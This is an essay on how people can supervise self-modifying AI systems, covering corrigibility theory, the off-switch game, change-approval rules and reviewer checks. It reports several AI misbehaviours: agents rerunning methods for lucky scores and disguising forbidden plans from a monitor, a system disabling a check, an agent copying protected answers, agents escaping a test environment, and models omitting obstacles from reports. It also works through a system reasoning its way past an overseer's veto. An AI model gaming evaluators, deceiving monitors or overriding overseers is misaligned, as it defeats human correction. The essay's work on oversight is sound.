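In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI systems a large share of one kind of research. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking, in smaller models. Each agent invented a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

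The agents reduced all ten problems. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human method on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human methods closed 20%.

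Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the best of that many also makes a lucky result more likely.

Human ideas didn't seem to help the agents. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This matters for supervision because it means people had little left to teach the agents by demonstration on these problems.

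People still decided what counted as success. They chose which ten problems to work on, which models to fix and which benchmarks to count. Before accepting a benchmark, they checked about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand. They banned the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a more capable model. They also set how much general ability a model could lose before the evaluator rejected it.

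That last decision shows how much depends on which tests people choose. The score for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator accepted these losses because its test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. A person who cared about how well the models followed instructions might have rejected some of them or asked for a larger test.

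AI systems did most of the reviewing. Before an agent could train a model, one AI monitor checked that its code obeyed the rules and another checked that the code matched the agent's written description. Any later change to the code needed new approval. After the runs, a further monitor searched the records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan.

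These figures are encouraging, but they include only the cheating the monitor found. The monitor and the agents ran on the same model, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also noted that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The agents had to describe every method in a short paper that a person could understand, but the experiment measured how well the methods worked, not how well people could judge them.

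In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's safety score to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. So a somewhat weaker AI can help improve a stronger one when people supply a way to measure success. The researchers chose problems with such a measure and warned that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also pointed out that people can't assign an agent to fix a failure they haven't discovered yet, because it has no benchmark.

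### Corrigibility

Good feedback achieves little if a system prevents people from acting on it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its makers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
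4. It preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A simple program meets the first two conditions because it can't do otherwise. An agent capable enough to consider disabling its off switch, or persuading people not to use it, may not meet them, because for almost any goal it will achieve more if it keeps running.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when its makers press a button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 50% chance that its makers will press the button. It could manipulate them to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either manipulation reduces its score by one point if it finishes the task. Its expected scores are as follows.

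| Reward for shutting down | No manipulation | Discourages its makers from pressing | Provokes its makers into pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent tries to prevent the shutdown, and if it is too high, the agent tries to cause one. The agent leaves the decision to its makers only when shutting down and carrying on are worth about the same to it. The value of carrying on changes as the agent works, so Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the shutdown reward to match what the agent expects to get from carrying on.

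This method fails when an agent can modify itself. Suppose it can choose between two versions of its own code. One will score 10 points but ignores the shutdown button, and the other will score 9.99 points and obeys it. The agent chooses the version that ignores the button. The adjustment gives it the same score in a shutdown as it would get by carrying on, so it has no reason to give up even a hundredth of a point to keep the button working. It would drop its shutdown code even if it had no objection to being switched off, because the code does nothing to raise its score.

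The method also gives the agent a reason to press the button itself. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it should expect 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent's expected score under the formula is then 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

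Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions. Researchers have since proved that some agents meet similar conditions, but only under restrictive assumptions about the agent and its surroundings. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggested building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argued that such an AI could act as a trip wire, since one that became dangerously capable might use its abilities to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would threaten people to make them shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argued that designers could overcome this problem.

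### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept correction because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and let her decide. The robot aims only to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know for certain whether she would want the action.

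Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is good. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to an overseer who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Real overseers make mistakes. If an overseer decides wrongly 10% of the time, she allows 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, still much better than the alternatives. But the result changes if the robot is more confident.

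| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch itself off | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to an overseer who errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

At 99% confidence, the robot expects to do better by acting alone than by asking the fallible overseer. With these payoffs, it stops deferring once its confidence exceeds about 95%. If the overseer made mistakes only 1% of the time, the robot would defer until its confidence reached about 99.5%.

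Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. Let U be the value of the action to the person and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. In words, Δ is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. In the example with a fallible overseer, it is 4.6 at 60% confidence and −0.81 at 99%. If the overseer always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

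A robot sometimes shouldn't defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A robot made less certain than the evidence warrants will also ask when it doesn't need to, and they found that this problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game covers only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of decisions, and the AI can act or ask at each one. Its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned instead of from uncertainty about what people want. The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

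Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about goals isn't enough to keep an AI open to correction. They imagined an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which it has to learn about by observation. The AI might be very unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that maximising satisfaction is the right goal.

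### When a new system is wrongly confident

A newly built system may be very confident without good reason, because it has no track record to check its confidence against. Suppose a system is 99% sure that its edits are good, but only 60% of them are. It calculates that acting alone gains 0.81 per edit compared with asking the fallible overseer. In reality, the expected value of each edit is −2 if it acts alone and 4.6 if it asks, so acting alone loses 6.6 per edit. The opposite mistake does much less harm in this example. A system that was right 99% of the time but only 60% confident would ask unnecessarily and lose 0.81 per edit, plus the overseer's time.

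A refusal wouldn't necessarily change the confident system's decision. The system accounts for the overseer's 10% error rate, but it estimates that 99% of its edits are good. When she refuses one, it therefore calculates a 92% chance that she is wrong and an expected gain of 7.5 from going ahead anyway. If it had started with the correct figure of 60%, it would have calculated an 86% chance that the edit was bad. Advice therefore has the least effect on an overconfident system, which needs it most, and a veto protects people from such a system only if the system can't override it.

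The overconfidence should be easy to detect if the overseer can find out how the edits turned out. She could ask the system to state its confidence before each of ten edits, then count the failures. A system that was right 60% of the time would fail at least twice in about 95% of trials, whereas one that was right 99% of the time would do so in only 0.4%. Ten edits would be far too few to reveal a rare failure, and an edit that causes damage months later would count as a success.

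## How self-modifying systems should be supervised

If a system changes itself hundreds of times a day, its overseers won't have time to study every change. They have to decide which changes a person must approve beforehand, which ones software can check, and how good a record the system needs before they check less.

### Four failures and four measures

The first four premises of the argument describe four ways for self-improvement to go wrong. A different measure suits each.

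| Failure | Measure | A case it might have caught | What it would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread goal | An evaluator that the system can't edit | Eurisko's rule H59, which took credit for other rules' discoveries | A goal that the evaluator's authors also got wrong |
| Unchecked change | Fresh tests, including tests of abilities the change wasn't meant to affect | Absolute Zero's loss of safety while it practised coding | Very rare failures, and harms nobody thought to test for |
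| Damaged judgement | Saved versions that someone else decides when to restore | Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which disabled a check and got a perfect score | Damage that began before the oldest saved version |
| Irreversible effect | Approval before a change can affect the outside world | An email tool that sends a patient's records to the wrong address | A bad change that the reviewer doesn't understand |

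The measures depend on one another. A saved version helps only if a test reveals the damage, and a test reveals little if the system can edit the test. Nobody seems to have tried all four together on a self-modifying system, so the case for them rests on the separate failures each addresses.

An evaluator should run somewhere the system can't reach, and the correct answers should be kept there too. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It used a flaw in the testing system to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Protecting the evaluator from edits isn't enough to prevent this, because the agent didn't need to change the marking once it could get at the answer.

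Before a system first modifies itself, people can list results they would reject no matter how high the score, in case the evaluator leaves out something they care about. For a coding assistant, the list might include edited tests, deleted files and any step that skips the user's consent.

### Which changes need approval

Two questions settle most cases: can people undo everything the change might cause, including its effects outside the system, and does the change affect the evaluator? The evaluator here includes the test answers, the logs, the saved versions and the code that determines when to ask a person.

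| Kind of change | Example from a coding assistant | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible, and leaves the evaluator alone | Rewriting its notes on how to search files, on an isolated computer | Automatic tests, a saved copy and a log that people can read later |
| Could have lasting effects outside, but leaves the evaluator alone | Giving itself a tool that sends email | A person approves it before it takes effect |
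| Reversible, but touches the evaluator | Removing a test that often fails for no good reason | A person approves it before it takes effect |
| Could have lasting effects outside, and touches the evaluator | Loosening the rule on which emails need a person's consent | The assistant may suggest it, but people make the change themselves |

Changes to the evaluator need approval even when people can reverse them, because restoring the old evaluator doesn't reverse the decisions the new one made. If a faulty test runs for a week and lets through 20 changes a day, an engineer who discovers the fault has to recheck 140 changes.

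The system shouldn't decide which row a change belongs in, because it might describe a new email tool as a minor convenience, perhaps by mistake. Ordinary software outside the system can sort most changes by checking which files, permissions and network connections they involve. Changes the software can't sort should go to a person.

Changes to weights don't fit this scheme easily, since nobody can tell by reading them what they affect. It makes more sense to let the system retrain in isolation, test the result broadly, and require approval before the new version leaves isolation. A system could then complete 500 training steps with only one decision from a person. That decision would rest on test results, so the tests would have to cover much more than the skill the system was practising.

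Small losses can also add up. Suppose the automatic check allows a change if the safety score falls by no more than half a point, because a drop that small could be due to chance. After 40 changes, the score could be 20 points lower even though every change passed. The check should therefore compare each new version with the last version a person approved, as well as with the one just before it.

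The same rules can cover a model that helps build its successor. A research agent with a fault of its own could influence later systems in the same way as the compromised agent that Sarma and colleagues warned about. So a company should get approval before using a new model in its own research, not only before selling it to the public.

Companies tend to use the model's capability as the trigger instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that its model Astra needed stronger safeguards because it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Capability thresholds help people judge how much harm a model could do, but they can't replace rules about particular changes, because a fairly weak assistant with access to a hospital's email could do lasting harm without crossing any of them.

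### Relaxing supervision on a record

Suppose a coding assistant has made 300 changes of one kind, people have checked every one, and none has failed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For any long record with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of changes closely approximates this bound.

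| Changes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 changes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | A day and a half |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 years |

The acceptable bound on the failure rate depends on the harm. A rate of up to 1% may be fine for changes that a backup can undo, so an overseer could stop requiring approval for those after a couple of weeks. The same rate is far too high for changes that might leak patients' records. For the worst harms, a system would have to work under full supervision for years before its record justified much trust, and people would probably do better to keep requiring approval for those changes.

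The count doesn't have to restart after a single failure. With one failure, the assistant would need about 470 changes, instead of 300, to bring the bound down to 1%. But an engineer should find out why the change failed before she continues counting, since the cause may also affect changes that looked fine.

The calculation assumes that people recognise every failure. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean changes put the bound at about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent. If the assistant rewords the same note 300 times, the record is hardly better than that of one change. Where harm takes months to appear, a change shouldn't count until those months have passed.

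A system's record with one kind of change also doesn't carry over to a new kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports that the agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures don't measure whether the agents avoided harm, but someone who had only watched them monitor training runs would have been far too confident in their ability to write that code.

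The choice of tasks can also make a record look better. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the company warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. A self-modifying system could similarly build up a long clean record by making mostly easy changes.

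Overseers therefore need to keep a separate count for each kind of change, and to restart a count when the system changes whatever produces those changes. If an assistant has made 300 good edits to its notes and then receives new weights, those edits no longer support the 1% bound. They are still some evidence about the new version, particularly if the two versions behave alike in tests.

Systems that can tell when people are watching pose a further problem. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, conceded that its models' awareness of being evaluated significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety. Such a system might behave well for 300 supervised changes and differently afterwards.

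Random checks that the system can't predict would help, though they catch failures slowly. Suppose an engineer stops approving changes and instead reviews a random 10% of them afterwards. If 1% of changes fail and she recognises every failure she sees, she will find about one failure per 1,000 changes, and by then about ten changes will have failed. She can accept that if a backup can undo all ten, which is another reason to relax supervision of reversible changes first.

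### What waiting costs

Suppose an improvement takes nine hours of work and one hour of review. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the total falls from ten hours to 1.9, and the review takes up more than half of it. However fast the AI becomes, the whole process can never be more than ten times faster unless somebody shortens the review.

Human review delays improvements, some of which will be useful and a few of which may make the system safer. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose each review costs $100 in wages and lost time, one change in 100 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Preventing one harm then takes an average of 200 reviews and costs $20,000. The reviews are worth it only if the average harm they prevent would cost more than that.

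If automatic tests have already removed nine in ten of the harmful changes, the figure rises to about $200,000. Few mistakes on an isolated computer with good backups would cost that much, but a leak of medical records easily could. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of harmful changes in such systems, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Good automatic tests weaken the case for having a person approve reversible changes much more than the case for having a person approve changes that could do enormous harm.

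Sorting the changes also keeps the workload manageable. At 15 minutes each, 200 changes a day would take 50 hours to review. If only 5% of them need approval, the reviews take two and a half hours. A system that made changes ten times faster would need 25 hours of review a day, and its overseers would have to hire more reviewers, group changes together or slow the system down.

### Reviewers who only seem to review

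A common worry is that people who have to approve a stream of changes will start approving them without checking. The workload at OpenAI suggests how this could happen. Infobae reports that each researcher there ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. If a working day is eight hours, that is about 46 hours of agent work. Someone who spent eight hours only reviewing it would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

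According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, AI agents' work often needs close supervision because assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's researchers also complained of low-quality output that they had to review carefully before running anything at a larger scale.

A company can test whether a reviewer is really checking changes by slipping some with known faults into the queue, on a system where they can do no harm, and counting how many she refuses. This is a better test than her approval rate, because if one change in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100. If she catches all 20 of 20 planted faults, the 95% lower bound on her catch rate is about 86%, at least for faults of that sort. If she catches only three, the approval step does little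 except add delay.

A reviewer needs to see the change itself and test results from a source other than the system, because the system's own summary may leave out the problems she is looking for. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that two models it released in November were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

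Automated reviewers can keep up with any number of changes and can be good at finding faults. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team's essay on two case studies, describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. Automated reviews of the agents' drafts raised many of the objections that the original authors later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

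The automated reviews were useful feedback, but no one with the power to refuse acted on them during the work. There were only two cases, and the authors knew they were reading an AI's work. Even so, the result suggests that it would be sensible for an automated reviewer to check every change for faults and for a person to decide what to do about the serious ones.

A second reviewer helps only by catching bad changes that the first one misses. If an automated reviewer and a person each miss 10% of bad changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the person simply follows the automated verdict, 10% get through. The person should therefore judge a serious change before seeing the automated verdict.

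Automated monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. In the post Kumari summarises, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative, because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing it out. OpenAI is trying to combine reading this reasoning with monitoring activity inside the model. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI development can safely go.

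Automated review is probably enough for reversible changes that don't affect the evaluator, and human review would add little except delay. Human approval is worth more when a change could cause lasting harm or affects the evaluator, provided someone checks that the reviewer is actually examining the changes.

### What the laboratories do

As far as outsiders can tell, no laboratory has published a rule that sorts its models' changes in this way. Most of what the companies publish is about how much of the research AI now does. For a long time, outsiders had little to compare with claims such as Anthropic's that Claude leads 26% of its research.

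METR, the evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its results on 5 November 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, summarises them. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

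METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

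In the study, people still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. It saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company may not speed up as much as its individual employees do. For example, if staff did half of their work 12 times faster and the other half no faster, they would finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast. Human review could easily be in the half that didn't speed up.

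METR was also acting as an outside reviewer, and there is some evidence that it doesn't approve companies' claims automatically. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models.

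Other people can't easily check METR's work, however. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the November study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made checking harder, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it means the public has to trust METR's judgement.

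Anthropic also has to judge when it has crossed its own thresholds. It wrote in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought Anthropic had already met that definition. Both may be acting in good faith, but a company that interprets its own limits has some of the same problems as a system that can edit its evaluator.

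Companies can also withdraw a model after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in the original S-1 that some abilities may be discovered only after release, and that the company might then have to withdraw or retrain models at significant expense. That expense gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly before release, but it may also tempt them to leave a faulty model in use.

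### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were looking for answers to a test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence about how well companies contain their agents, but only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because the agents were not upgrading themselves.

OpenAI responded by pausing some model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The company later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new advanced models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any security incident.

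These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for safety reasons and survive the delay. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had done something it hadn't intended. Pausing at that point is closer to restoring a saved version than to approving a change beforehand, and it works only for harm that people can still repair.

A safety case is a way to do the checking earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a system that changes itself, the company would have to make this argument before training or internal use, and again when the system had changed enough to undermine the old one. Someone able and willing to reject the argument would still have to review it.

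### Slowing down, and telling recursion apart

Pachocki strongly expects the present pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, and he called for extreme caution. He wants AI development to go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. He thinks companies should strengthen alignment, monitoring and human oversight as they go on, and coordinate a slowdown if they need time to build confidence in those safeguards.

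He doubted that voluntary promises would be enough and suggested that the companies' own policies might have to become mandatory standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved. He wasn't asking for a halt, since more capable systems could also help find security flaws and detect rogue agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

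OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. This resembles relaxing supervision of a system as it builds a good record, but it would apply to the whole industry.

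The proposal requires a measure of capability. OpenAI chose perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

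Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks the debate confuses weak recursion with strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology plays an important part in making better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers have always used software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

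Ball accepts that METR's study is good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, because people probably specified most of the "well-specified tasks" on which the models improved. METR was confident that growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, but Ball points out that laboratories have also greatly increased the compute they use to run models, which much AI research relies on.

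He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because every leading company's safety plans depend on AI for monitoring and research. But he wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, and he supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies, disclosing incidents even when they cause no harm, and auditing companies' safety practices. He and Pachocki therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. They differ mainly on whether fast progress under human direction is itself a reason to slow down.

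Ball's distinction helps explain why the same evidence alarms some people and not others, but it is harder to apply to a company that is gradually moving from one kind to the other. Infobae reports that when OpenAI's researchers named the central ideas behind the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

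Such a change doesn't require anyone to hand over control. People could keep approving every research plan while understanding less and less of what they approve, and the company would still look like a case of weak recursion. Ball insists that people should be in control "not just in name but in actual fact", so his position depends on being able to tell real review from rubber-stamping.

Competition makes supervision harder. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the original filing, Anthropic won't slow its research alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate more of that research. OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that reviews its models' changes carefully will fall behind one that doesn't, unless both have to follow the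 same rules.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND looked for policies that would work reasonably well however quickly self-improvement develops. They worried that AI abilities could grow faster than institutions can adapt, and that the time left to set up oversight is shrinking. They found a lack of systematic reporting, which is probably the easiest problem to fix because people don't have to agree on how fast progress will be. OpenAI also thinks laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

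Most indicators that companies now publish are about speed, such as how many tasks agents finish and how much computing they use. Regulators could also ask how many changes took effect without a person's approval, how many a reviewer rejected, and how many planted faults the reviewers caught.
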